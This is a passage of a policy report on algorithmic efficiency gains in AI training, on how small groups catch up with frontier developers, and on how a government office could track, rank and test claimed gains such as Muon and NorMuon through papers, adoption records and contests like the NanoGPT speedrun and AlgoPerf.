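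A change in the rate can greatly affect how long the fall takes. Suppose the compute requirement falls 6-fold a year until it reaches 10^23 FLOP, then 2-fold a year. The first stage takes 2.6 years and the second takes 6.6, for a total of 9.2 years instead of the 5.1 it would take at a steady 6-fold rate.

Such a small run may also be limited in what it can produce. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens of text. A model of that size has limited room for facts, however good the training method. Better data could counteract this, since Patel and Han suspect that carefully chosen text helps small models more than large ones. The times in the table are probably too short for broad knowledge, but they may be about right for a narrow skill that a small model can learn from well-chosen examples.

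### More access and a longer lead

Cheaper hardware also helps small groups, because their budgets are in dollars. Pilz and colleagues use the term compute investment efficiency for the performance a developer gets from each dollar spent on training compute. It rises when algorithms improve or when chips of the same speed become cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubles about every two years. If algorithms alone made training 3 times cheaper each year, a 10,000-fold fall in cost would take 8.4 years. Adding the hardware gains would shorten this to 6.4 years.

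"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" models two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. Because this benefits the largest developers too, they tend to reach each new ability first, followed by companies with medium budgets, and then by academic groups and individuals.

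Suppose a large developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a university group with 10^22, and both become ten times as efficient each year. After four years, the group can match the model the developer has today. If neither has increased its compute, the developer still has 10,000 times as much, and the group is still four years behind.

In practice, the developer will probably have increased its compute. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the developer kept up that pace for the four years, it would have 6.25 million times as much compute as the group. The group would then need another 1.7 years, rather than one, to match the model the developer trains a year from now. Large developers can also keep their best methods secret, which would slow the group further.

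The lead shrinks when better performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy, and a larger budget could add almost nothing to that. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leaders reach one, further efficiency gains help only those who are still catching up. But in direct contests such as high-speed trading, even a tiny lead can be very valuable.

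### A fixed dangerous capability

The largest developers reach new abilities first and keep their lead, so they will probably be the first to discover a new danger. Small groups still matter for safety when a danger appears at a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model above some level can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The risk depends on how many people can obtain such a model, and it remains even if a company elsewhere has a much better one.

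Large developers could use their better models for defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could offer tools that detect cyberattacks by weaker models, and could run more copies of their models than an attacker could. But some technologies favor the attacker. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

The delay before others catch up also gives society time to prepare. By the estimates above, the delay is between 2.25 and 8.4 years for a 10,000-fold difference in compute. A small lab's method shortens it for everyone who can use the method, including people with no connection to the lab. The lab may not want to build anything dangerous, so monitoring only its own models would miss most of this effect.

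For some dangers there is little or no delay. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which eight H100s could perform in about nine hours. Pilz and colleagues note that similar biological tools could be important in developing weapons. A group could train such a tool today without further efficiency gains.

Their model also assumes that each group has only the AI models it trains itself. A group that downloads or steals a model gets its abilities without paying to train it. Catch-up adds little to the risk if a developer has already released a dangerous model. It adds the most when the leading developers keep such a model closed and secure, because training a new one may then be the only way to get the capability.

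### Could efficiency end compute-based governance?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. The system Barnett considers would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that undermines the ban. It works only if training dangerous models requires large, monitored clusters and models trained with less compute than the limit stay harmless. Dangerous models include any that could greatly speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

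Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit, and dangerous models would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. One H100 can perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at the speed assumed above. If the first dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP, one H100 could train a similar model in a year after about two to eight years of efficiency gains at the rates Barnett cites. A consumer graphics card is slower, so reaching that point would take somewhat longer.

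Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government can return seized chips or reopen a data center, but it cannot withdraw a published method that researchers already know. Barnett therefore thinks stopping AI progress for more than a few months would require some limits on research. Officials might track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. This is easier because few people can advance the most capable models, but researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part. Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

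One reply is that the high end of Barnett's range, MIRI's 60-fold figure, measures how fast others catch up with a model that already exists. They can train on its outputs, copy its developer's methods and be encouraged by knowing that the goal is possible. Under a ban that worked, nobody would have trained the dangerous model, so nobody could learn from it. The rate of progress at the frontier is a better guide, and Ho and colleagues put it at about 6-fold. This lower rate makes the window longer but does not keep it open indefinitely.

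The ban itself might also slow progress, since Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at large scale need the most compute to find and validate. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study would have been possible under a strict compute cap, so a cap alone might only delay the problem. A stronger objection to the graphics-card scenario is that the evidence that a 10,000-fold gain is possible in very small runs is weak.

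Compute rules can also be useful without making dangerous models impossible to build. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to share information about their models and test them for new risks, because those developers are likely to encounter a new danger first. Laws with compute thresholds can support this even after smaller groups have matched the abilities of older models. Barnett accepts that much of the proposed monitoring matters less to governments that would settle for less safety and rely on legal liability or company reports. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a warning and a few years to prepare would be enough. They might be enough against cyberattacks, if defenders can fix the weaknesses in time, but not against a weapon that has no good defense.

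Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows how much progress would be too much, and governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it. The measures Barnett recommends for now include tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring developers to report their models' capabilities. None of the measures restricts efficiency research, but one would affect small groups directly by having governments limit sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing time from large data centers instead.

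## Following papers, code and model releases

Many small-scale research groups publish their findings, so the cheapest way to follow their work is to read what they publish. A monitoring office could collect papers and code, record each claimed efficiency gain, and later check which methods developers of large models have adopted. This would require no new legal powers or access to anyone's computers. But it would miss whatever groups keep private and depend on figures from researchers who have reason to report large gains.

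### From a claim to a ranking

The office would have to look beyond journals and conferences. If it had read only formal papers in 2024, it would have missed both the optimizer Muon and the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where Muon became known. *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a post on the website of Muon's lead author as its source for the optimizer, and the speedrun exists mainly as a public collection of code.

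Software can do much of the first reading. Since at least 2020, researchers have been building programs that extract results from papers, judging by the systems listed in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (2025). An analyst then completes an entry for each claim, recording the old and new methods, the measure of performance, and the number of parameters and training tokens for each model. The entry also records how the researchers chose the settings for both methods and how many times they repeated the runs.

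The next step is to convert each claim to a compute-equivalent gain, because papers express gains in different units. If a new method reaches the old method's loss in a fraction p fewer training steps, and every step takes the same compute, the gain is 1/(1 − p). A claim of 20 percent fewer steps is thus a gain of 1.25. Other papers report a lower loss after the same amount of training. To convert that, the analyst needs the old method's scaling curve. If it follows the power law L = E + A × C^(−α), where E is the loss that no training can remove, then:

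gain = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98 and α is 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues fitted for their transformers. The gain is 1.18 if E is 1.7 but 1.07 if E is zero. Few papers on new optimizers include the runs needed to estimate E, so many of these conversions will be rough.

The office also has to remove duplicates, because the same claim can appear in a blog post, a preprint, a conference paper and then a textbook. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the claim that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, although Wen and colleagues had found a speedup of at most 1.4x in 2025. The office should not count the guide as a second measurement.

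Finally, the office ranks the methods by priority for testing. Ranking them by claimed gain would favor badly measured gains, which are more likely to be very large. Muon's claimed gain was twofold and its measured gain was 1.4, roughly the square root of two, so as a crude first correction the office could take the square root of any new optimizer's claimed gain. It could then move a method up the list if the gain holds or grows across several model sizes, if the code is public, or if an unconnected group has started using the method.

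None of this is expensive by government standards. If software narrowed the flow to 20 claims a week and each took an analyst three hours, the work would take 60 hours a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Rerunning the experiments would cost more, so the ranking matters.

### NorMuon as an example

Li and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, developed NorMuon because Muon changes some neurons (rows of a weight matrix) much more than others. NorMuon keeps a running average of the squared changes in each row and divides the row's change by the square root of that average, which evens out the rows. This requires storing only one extra number per row.

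They trained models with 1.1 and 5.4 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, which took about two and seven days respectively on 16 A100 chips. They then reported how many fewer steps Muon and NorMuon needed to reach AdamW's final loss. The table converts those figures to gains.

| | 1.1 billion parameters | 5.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the AdamW run (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
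| Training tokens per parameter | 45 | 9 |
| Fewer steps than AdamW: Muon | 10.43% | 6.08% |
| Fewer steps than AdamW: NorMuon | 21.74% | 13.91% |
| Gain of Muon over AdamW | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Gain of NorMuon over AdamW | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| Gain of NorMuon over Muon | 1.14 | 1.09 |

A program that copied the NorMuon abstract would get the gains on the smaller model wrong. The abstract lists "21.74% better training efficiency than Adam" and an 11.31 percent improvement over Muon. The 21.74 percent is a reduction in training steps, so the efficiency gain over Adam is 1.28x, not 1.22x. The 11.31 percent is NorMuon's percentage reduction relative to Adam minus Muon's, but dividing the step counts gives a gain over Muon of 1.14x.

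Chip time has its own entry because each NorMuon step on the larger model took 2.9 percent longer than an AdamW step. For a developer who pays by the hour, this lowers the gain on that model from 1.16 to 1.13.

NorMuon's gain over AdamW is smaller for the larger model. Taken at face value, the decline gives an exponent k of about −0.06, close to the −0.05 that fits Wen and colleagues' results for Muon. At that rate, NorMuon would lose its advantage at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But both models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had only a fifth as many tokens per parameter, and either its size or this lower ratio could explain the decline. On two smaller models in the speedrun's setup, Muon needed 6 percent more steps than NorMuon at 124 million parameters and 15 percent more at 350 million. From the smallest of the four models to the largest, NorMuon's gain over Muon is 1.06,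 1.15, 1.14 and 1.09, with no clear trend.

The most important missing number is the loss AdamW would have reached with its best learning rate. Li and colleagues used a base learning rate of 4 × 10^−4 and don't report tuning it for AdamW at either model size. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) used a rate five times as high for AdamW on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The two setups differ in data and other settings, so this doesn't prove that Li and colleagues' rate was too low. But Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate. If a better rate made AdamW 1.16 times as fast on Li and colleagues' larger model, NorMuon's gain over AdamW at that size would disappear. NorMuon's gain over Muon is somewhat more reliable, because the two methods are so similar that a poor setting probably hurts both.

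Li and colleagues also show their losses only as curves and report no repeated runs, so an analyst can't tell how much of the difference is chance. They don't say whether they made shorter NorMuon runs or read the step counts off the full-length curve. The learning rate falls to zero at the end of training, which usually lowers the loss, so reading the counts off the full-length curve would make NorMuon look worse than it is.

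The code is public, and filling the gap would be cheap. One AdamW run at the smaller size would take eight H100s a little over a day. At the $1.80 per GPU-hour that Heim and Koessler assume, trying five learning rates would cost about $2,000.

The office should record NorMuon alongside related optimizers. Li and colleagues mention AdaMuon, developed by other researchers at about the same time, which also adjusts the size of Muon's changes. They tested a similar combination, which performed better than Muon but worse than NorMuon and needed about twice the memory. They also tested Dion, a variant of Muon with less overhead when training on many chips, which matched Muon exactly on the smaller model. A developer can use only one of these optimizers for a given set of parameters, so multiplying their gains would count most of the same progress several times.

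### Tracing adoption

In adoption tracing, an analyst reads what a developer has released about a large model, lists the methods the model uses, and looks up when each one first appeared.

An analyst can learn the number of layers, the type of attention and the other features of an open model's design from its configuration file, which the developer has to release because nobody could run the model without it. The file need not mention the optimizer, the data filtering or the learning-rate schedule, which affect the parameters during training but aren't needed to run the finished model. To identify these, the analyst needs the training code or a technical report.

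*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on an open Portuguese model, makes the adoption of Muon easy to track. It cites Muon's inventors, describes a trial on about 25 billion tokens, and lists which parts of the model were trained with Muon and which with AdamW. The developers chose Muon because they found that it made training steadier, with gradient volatility of 0.077 compared with 0.191 for AdamW alone. They called the evidence from large-scale use "anecdotal". Their adoption of Muon is therefore not proof that it saves compute.

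The evidence is stronger when a developer gives up a method that already works. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with AdamW and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, switched to Muon for V4 in 2026. The guide also lists Zhipu AI's GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon.

The delay from publication to adoption shows how long an office has to react:

- FlashAttention appeared in 2022, and Meta used it in Llama 3, released in 2024. That is a delay of about two years at most, since Meta may have used it earlier.
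- Muon appeared in 2024, and the Kimi team used it in Kimi K2 about a year later.
- DeepSeek's V4 followed in 2026, one to two years after Muon appeared.

A developer must choose an optimizer before training begins, so each decision came some months before the release. An office that wanted to warn anyone before the scale-up might have had only a few months to notice a method adopted as quickly as Muon. The three delays also come from successful methods, whereas most published methods never reach a large model.

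Tracing which methods large models have adopted comes too late to give a warning, but it can improve how an office ranks new methods. The office could check how many of the methods it rated highly in 2024 were in large models by 2026, and which adopted methods it had missed. If public code predicted adoption better than the size of the claimed gain did, the office could give public code more weight in its scoring.

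### Existing trackers

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed an office of roughly this kind, before any of the current compute thresholds existed. They wanted governments to track AI research through bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications), test results and open-source data. They also suggested using papers to estimate how much compute each result used, to learn where progress does and doesn't depend on large budgets. Governments would set the aims and keep the data and search tools, while universities or companies did some of the work. They advised starting with small pilot projects.

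They gave a reason for public ownership that also applies to tracking efficiency research by small groups, though such research was not their main concern. Existing trackers often lacked access to government data, and some belonged to institutions that might not last. Their own examples include biased facial recognition and deepfakes, and they wanted governments to use the same data to decide funding and compare countries.

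Their second point later proved true of Papers with Code. The website, which began in 2018 and later belonged to Meta, linked papers to their code and ranked the best results on each task. It hosted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera. Meta closed it in July 2025 and sent visitors to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The old data are still public, but nobody maintains the full set of leaderboards or the interface that let other programs read them, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, which is promoting its own replacement for the site.

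Niels (nielz_r), a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, is trying to revive Papers with Code. He explains in *Reviving Papers with Code* that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results himself. So far he has covered only high-impact papers that he already knew held records. By default, the site ranks papers by how quickly their code gains stars, a kind of public bookmark, on GitHub. This is a reasonable way to find popular work, but an obscure method from a small group would appear near the bottom.

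Other trackers collect useful data for different purposes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maps research by grouping papers linked by citations, which can show where a subject is growing and which institutions work on it. Stanford's AI Index counts publications by field. Whittlestone and Clark cite its finding that computer vision made up 31.7 percent of AI preprints in 2020. Such counts could reveal a surge of papers on optimizers, but a paper on a useless optimizer counts as much as a paper on an important one.

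Epoch AI's databases come closer, because they record the training compute and test scores of individual models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used such records to estimate that better algorithms produced 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in language models, and that larger models and more data produced the rest. These data can show that models are becoming more efficient, but they rarely show which method is responsible or which group found it.

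No government appears to publish a running record of efficiency claims and their adoption. An intelligence agency might keep one privately. The New York office that must report on AI safety each year from 2028 could start a public one.

### How nuclear inspectors read scientific papers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long experience of this kind of reading. In the 1990s, it began judging whether countries' declarations were complete, not only whether they were correct. *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue on Open Source and Geospatial Information* describes how public information has since become an established part of that judgment.

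*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors published material. Its Open-Source Information System continuously collects material from the web. Analysts review and label it, and subject experts check it before the agency combines it with countries' declarations and the results of its own inspections. Keyword searches find only documents that contain the chosen words, so the agency has experimented with software that ranks new documents by relevance and sorts them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. It has also shown interest in measuring how similar documents are, to detect new research and to match related work in cooperating countries. An AI office could use similarity measurements to recognize that two groups had published versions of the same optimizer under different names.

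Reading publications has helped nuclear inspectors find undeclared activities. The IAEA began investigating Egypt after publications by current and former officials of the country's atomic energy authority pointed to nuclear work that Egypt had not declared, according to *IAEA*, a 2005 news report in Arms Control Today. The agency raised the matter in September 2004 and then inspected Egyptian facilities. Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride and 16 experiments that irradiated small amounts of uranium between 1990 and 2003. The agency found no sign of a weapons program.

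The case supports reading the literature, but the papers were only a lead. The IAEA could compare them with a declaration, question the government and send inspectors. An AI office would have no declaration from a small lab to compare with its papers. Nuclear work also requires controlled material and can leave traces that inspectors can sample, while developing an optimizer takes an idea and a few days of chip time. The reading was also slow, as some of Egypt's undeclared work was between 15 and 40 years old when the agency reported it. Muon was used to train a trillion-parameter model far sooner after its release.

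Public sources can also be deliberately false. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that false information could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature, and Parada and colleagues add that generative AI makes forgeries easier. In efficiency research, forgery is probably a smaller problem than honest exaggeration, since a lab that wanted to hide a good method could just not publish it.

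### Errors and gaps in the public record

Weak baselines are an old problem. In 2019, researchers reported that LAMB, an optimizer for training with very large batches, beat Adam at batches of 16,384 examples and above when training Google's BERT. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and reached a loss of 1.277 at a batch size of 32,768, compared with LAMB's 1.342. An office that recorded only the original claim would have ranked the two optimizers in the wrong order for about two years.

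Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers often changes during a training run, so a paper that compares them partway through may favor a method that would have lost at the end. Analysts should record the point in training at which each paper compares methods.

Researchers also rarely publish failed ideas. If ten groups try a change and one gets a lucky result, the office may see only the success. Code repositories help a little, because some contain abandoned experiments.

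Citation counts are a poor way to correct for any of this, because citations take time to accumulate and well-known authors and methods attract more of them. Muon's twofold claim has persisted, which suggests that a famous result can spread faster than its correction. An office that used citations to decide what to read would learn about unpopular methods late or never. It could instead read a random sample of little-cited papers each month to estimate how many good methods it was missing.

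Closed developers leave the largest gap in adoption tracing. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimizers used to pretrain prominent language models. In a June 2026 version, every disclosed optimizer was a form of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Four entries were Muon or a variant of it, but seven were marked "Not disclosed", and some of those cover several models. If a closed developer has used a small lab's optimizer, outsiders may never find out. Adoption delays measured on open models may therefore be too long, because a closed developer could have adopted the method first.

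The number of new methods that go unpublished is much harder to estimate, and nobody appears to have measured it. The seven undisclosed entries show that large developers keep their choices private, but not whether those choices include methods unknown to outsiders. Among small groups, researchers are moving from universities to start-ups such as Flapping Airplanes, which suggests that the unpublished share is growing but doesn't show how fast.

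An office could still learn something by keeping a list of people who have invented methods that large models use, and noting when they stop publishing or join a company. Many people stop publishing for ordinary reasons, and the office wouldn't learn what the people on the list were working on, but it would learn which companies might be worth asking. This is closer to watching individuals than to reading papers, so the office would need clear limits on the personal information it kept.

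### Whether to publish the ranking

A reliable list of the best training methods would help anyone who wants to train a model, but it would help small groups most, by showing them which published methods are likely to hold up at larger scales. Large developers would gain less because they can run their own tests. Publishing the list could therefore do more to help other groups catch up than to advance the frontier, and some of those groups might be dangerous.

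The effect is probably small for a single method. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, NorMuon's gain of 1.16 equals about a month of progress. A ranked list that helped a group combine many methods correctly would have a larger effect. But the methods would already be public even if the list were secret, so a government that wanted to keep one from spreading would have to review it before publication.

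Publishing also makes the ranking more accurate. If the office posted its entry for NorMuon, with a note that AdamW's learning rate might be too low, Li and colleagues or another group could do the missing runs. Mistakes in a secret list would last longer, and outsiders couldn't check whether the office was exaggerating a danger to justify its budget. Whittlestone and Clark favored public rankings because they give developers something to compete over. They suggested rating AI systems by computational efficiency, like the Energy Star label on appliances. Such ratings would reward research that some governments may want to slow down, so an office concerned with catch-up should avoid turning its list into a contest.

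The office has good reason to publish the extracted claims, baselines and adoption delays, since they all come from public documents and private sites are already building their own leaderboards. Its own test results, however, add information that no paper contains. If the office found that a neglected method's gain grows with scale, announcing this could spread the method more than the original paper did. The office could tell the people responsible for safety about such a result and wait to publish it until an open model had adopted the method.

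## Testing claimed efficiency gains

A monitoring office can collect claims by reading papers and code, but weak baselines inflate many of these claims. To find out which gains are real, the office can follow public contests, rerun the experiments at several sizes, or look for finished models that score higher than expected for their training compute.

### Racing to a fixed loss

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, which made the Muon optimizer known, compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time. Under the February 2025 rules, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, they can change the model, the optimizer, the batch size and almost everything else, but not the training text or how it is split into tokens. In January 2025, when the record was about 3 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, but the organizers did not count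 the result.

Loss varies slightly between runs of the same program, so contestants have to submit enough runs to show (p < 0.01) that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. A program whose true average is just above the target would pass by luck less than once in a hundred attempts. The rule offers less protection against someone who tries hundreds of useless changes, because a few of those will pass.

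The record has fallen quickly in 2026. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an automated system from the AI company Recursive had reached 77.34 seconds. In late October, Brunborg (2026) claimed in *N-gram hinted language modeling* to have cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7.

| Date | Time | Main change |
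|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting program |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster attention over longer texts |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and optimizers |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | A learned correction to attention |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | Changes by Recursive's automated system |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | N-gram hints |

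An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Brunborg's program looks up hints based on n-grams and gives them to the model, which presumably leaves the model less to learn. Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all the earlier ones since 2025 combined. That is correct if improvements are measured as ratios, since the time fell 6-fold in this step, compared with 5.4-fold between the start of 2025 and the previous record.

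If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, a 6.7-second run takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or two billionths of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The hints may not help large models much, since those models learn common word sequences anyway. But an office should test the idea before dismissing it. An earlier record also used a table of token pairs, and METR traces part of that idea to Engram, a design from DeepSeek, which trains very large models.

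### What a falling record measures

Some speedrun records came from software upgrades. In October 2024, contestants cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes by installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard program for training neural networks. Another PyTorch upgrade in 2025 cut the record from 178 to 173.8 seconds. *Progress over Points* (2025), which turns the speedrun into a test for AI agents, argues that a new best time "strongly implies the discovery of language modeling innovations", but these two records don't fit that description.

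*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type, so the speedup can be broken down. Training time fell from 45 to 7.8 minutes over the first ten entries, a factor of 5.8. Changes to the model's architecture contributed a factor of 2.1, a tuned learning rate and a new position encoding together contributed 1.4, and Muon with its first refinements contributed another 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.3 came from the PyTorch upgrade, a more compact number format and a better distribution of work across the chips. Most of the early progress was therefore algorithmic, though much of it was not new. Of the first 31-fold speedup, METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented.

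A record also depends on everything already in the program. NorMuon, the variant of Muon that Li and colleagues tested, cut the time from 141.5 to 140.7 seconds, or 0.6 percent, and retuning it saved another 1.4 percent. In Li and colleagues' own tests on a model of this size, Muon needed 6 percent more steps than NorMuon. Extra time per step and overlap with earlier changes could explain the smaller saving in the record.

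A program's running time also depends on the machine. djdumpling's team measured the program it was trying to beat at 85.9 seconds on rented H100s, although the official time was about 81.8. The team's improvement saved only 0.6 seconds, so a comparison between different machines would have hidden it.

Time is also a different measure from compute, so an office that read the speedrun's times as compute-equivalent gains would greatly overestimate progress. METR cites two analyses of progress since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. In one, training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, and in the other, training costs fell about 75-fold, but the estimated growth in efficiency per FLOP was only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year in both.

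The contest's optimizer track, which Prime Intellect used to test its agents, avoids much of this problem by counting steps and fixing the model, data and batch size. If every step takes the same compute, the best claimed human result on the track is a gain of about 1.27 over the agents' starting program. The track also provides a well-tuned baseline, which many optimizer papers lack. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses this baseline, comparing eight runs of a new optimizer with ten public runs of a tuned Muon. But the new optimizer's settings were developed for this track, so a good result might not carry over to other models.

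### Fitting a method to one task

Contestants look for anything that helps with the contest's specific model, text and target. Until the organizers banned it in early 2025, some used a software option that took about 25 minutes to prepare the program before the clock started and saved about 3 seconds afterwards. This wouldn't be worthwhile for a single training run, but it made sense under the contest rules.

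Short runs also favor methods that work immediately. djdumpling's team tried four published optimizers, including AdaMuon and a version of Adam that needs no learning-rate schedule, and none improved the record. The team thinks these optimizers build up information too slowly, needing more than 1,500 steps to warm up when the whole run had 1,440. One of them, AdEMAMix, averages gradients over tens of thousands of steps. Some of the tests also had early bugs, so the failures are only weak evidence against the optimizers.

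Two years of tuning also tends to make additions succeed more easily than replacements, because a replacement has to beat a component that contestants have adjusted for months. The Yale students' successful change added 36 adjustable numbers to attention, replaced nothing, and lowered the loss just enough to let them drop 30 training steps. An office that followed only the records would miss some good replacements because nobody had tuned the rest of the program to suit them.

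The organizers accept that some of the methods probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. The October 2024 program was about 3.5 times as fast as the original on the small model. In the one larger test they offer, it trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for a standard program, a 2.5-fold saving on a model twelve times as large. The comparison is rough because the small-model figure is based on time to reach a loss and the larger one on cost to reach a test score, but it suggests that most of the gain carried over to the larger model.

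Contests can also measure gains poorly when the target becomes too easy. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar race for models that learn from linked database tables. The record run passed the target at its first scheduled check, after 100 updates, so it may have needed less training time. Checking also took about 60 percent of the 306 seconds recorded. The paper calls its records "not controlled comparisons" and adds repeated runs under matched conditions and a test on databases left out of training.

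Other organizers have changed the rules to discourage narrow tricks. nanochat requires improvements to work on models of several depths. OpenAI's parameter-golf contest sets a fixed budget instead of a target loss, according to *record submissions*. Contestants get ten minutes of training and ten minutes of evaluation on eight H100s, and a new record must beat the old one by 0.005 nats, the unit used for loss here.

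### AlgoPerf's wider range of tasks

AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, tests each entry on tasks including image recognition, speech recognition and translation. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced the competition, which is meant to end a "cycle of hype and abandonment" around new methods. The organizers run every algorithm on the same hardware and measure how long it takes to reach a set target on each task. They add held-out variants of the tasks to penalize algorithms that fit only the known ones.

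Entrants choose between two sets of rules. Under external tuning, they provide a range of settings for the organizers to search, and must use the same range for every task. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must choose its own settings, but it gets more time to train. Both sets of rules make tuning part of the method, so an optimizer that works only after an expert has spent weeks adjusting it will score badly.

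*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyzes the first AlgoPerf competition. Distributed Shampoo, which like Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, won under external tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW, which doesn't require planning the learning rate in advance, won under self-tuning. djdumpling's team later rejected a schedule-free version of Adam for the speedrun, so an office that relied on the speedrun alone might have missed Schedule-Free AdamW.

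AlgoPerf gives better evidence than the speedrun that a method works on different kinds of problems. It doesn't train the same model at a series of sizes, though, so it can't show whether a gain will grow or shrink with compute. It also covers only training algorithms, not new architectures or better datasets.

### Rerunning a method at several sizes

A multi-size test measures a method's compute-equivalent gain at several amounts of compute and extrapolates the trend. At each amount, the office trains models with the old and new methods and uses the old method's loss curve to calculate the gain. The exponent k is the slope of the gains against compute on logarithmic axes.

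The forecast is very sensitive to k. If the office overestimates k by 0.05 and extends the trend from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, the predicted gain will be too high by a factor of:

(10^25/10^20)^0.05 = 10^0.25 ≈ 1.8

Most published optimizer gains are smaller than that, so an error of 0.05 can turn a harmful method into an apparently useful one.

Suppose an office tests a new optimizer at four levels and finds these gains:

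| Compute (FLOP) | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.20 |

A straight line through the logarithms has a k of −0.022 and predicts a gain of 0.98 at 10^25 FLOP, which would make the optimizer slightly worse than the old method. The uncertainty of that prediction follows from a standard formula for extending a fitted line:

error = s × √(1/n + (x − m)²/S)

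Here s is the typical error in the logarithm of each measured gain, n is the number of compute levels tested, x is the logarithm of the target compute, m is the average logarithm of the tested compute, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each tested level's logarithm and m. If each measured gain has a typical error of 10 percent, the 95 percent range for the gain at 10^25 runs from about 0.6 to 1.6. The optimizer might waste 40 percent of a developer's compute or reduce the compute needed by more than a third.

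Testing over a wider range of compute does the most to narrow the range around the predicted gain. With only the three lowest levels, that range would run from the predicted gain divided by 2.2 to the predicted gain multiplied by 2.2. With four levels the factor is 1.6, and a fifth level at 10^22 FLOP would reduce it to 1.4. These ranges assume that the straight line continues. It may not, since the gain from correcting the rule for dividing compute between parameters and text shrank and then grew.

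An office should spend more on tuning than on repeated runs. In djdumpling's tests, cutting 2 percent of the training steps raised the loss by about 0.004, while the loss typically varied by 0.0014 between identical runs. That variation was therefore equivalent to a change of less than 1 percent in compute. Wen and colleagues' retuning of AdamW showed that a badly chosen learning rate can matter far more.

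Equal tuning means giving both methods the same number of trials and an equally wide range of settings. The office could search broadly at 10^18 FLOP, narrow the range at the next two levels, and check a few values at the largest. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow. Copying the small model's settings to the large one would save money but could cause the decline the test is meant to measure. The office should also try at least two ratios of training text to parameters, because some optimizers overtake Muon at higher ratios.

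### How well small runs predict larger ones

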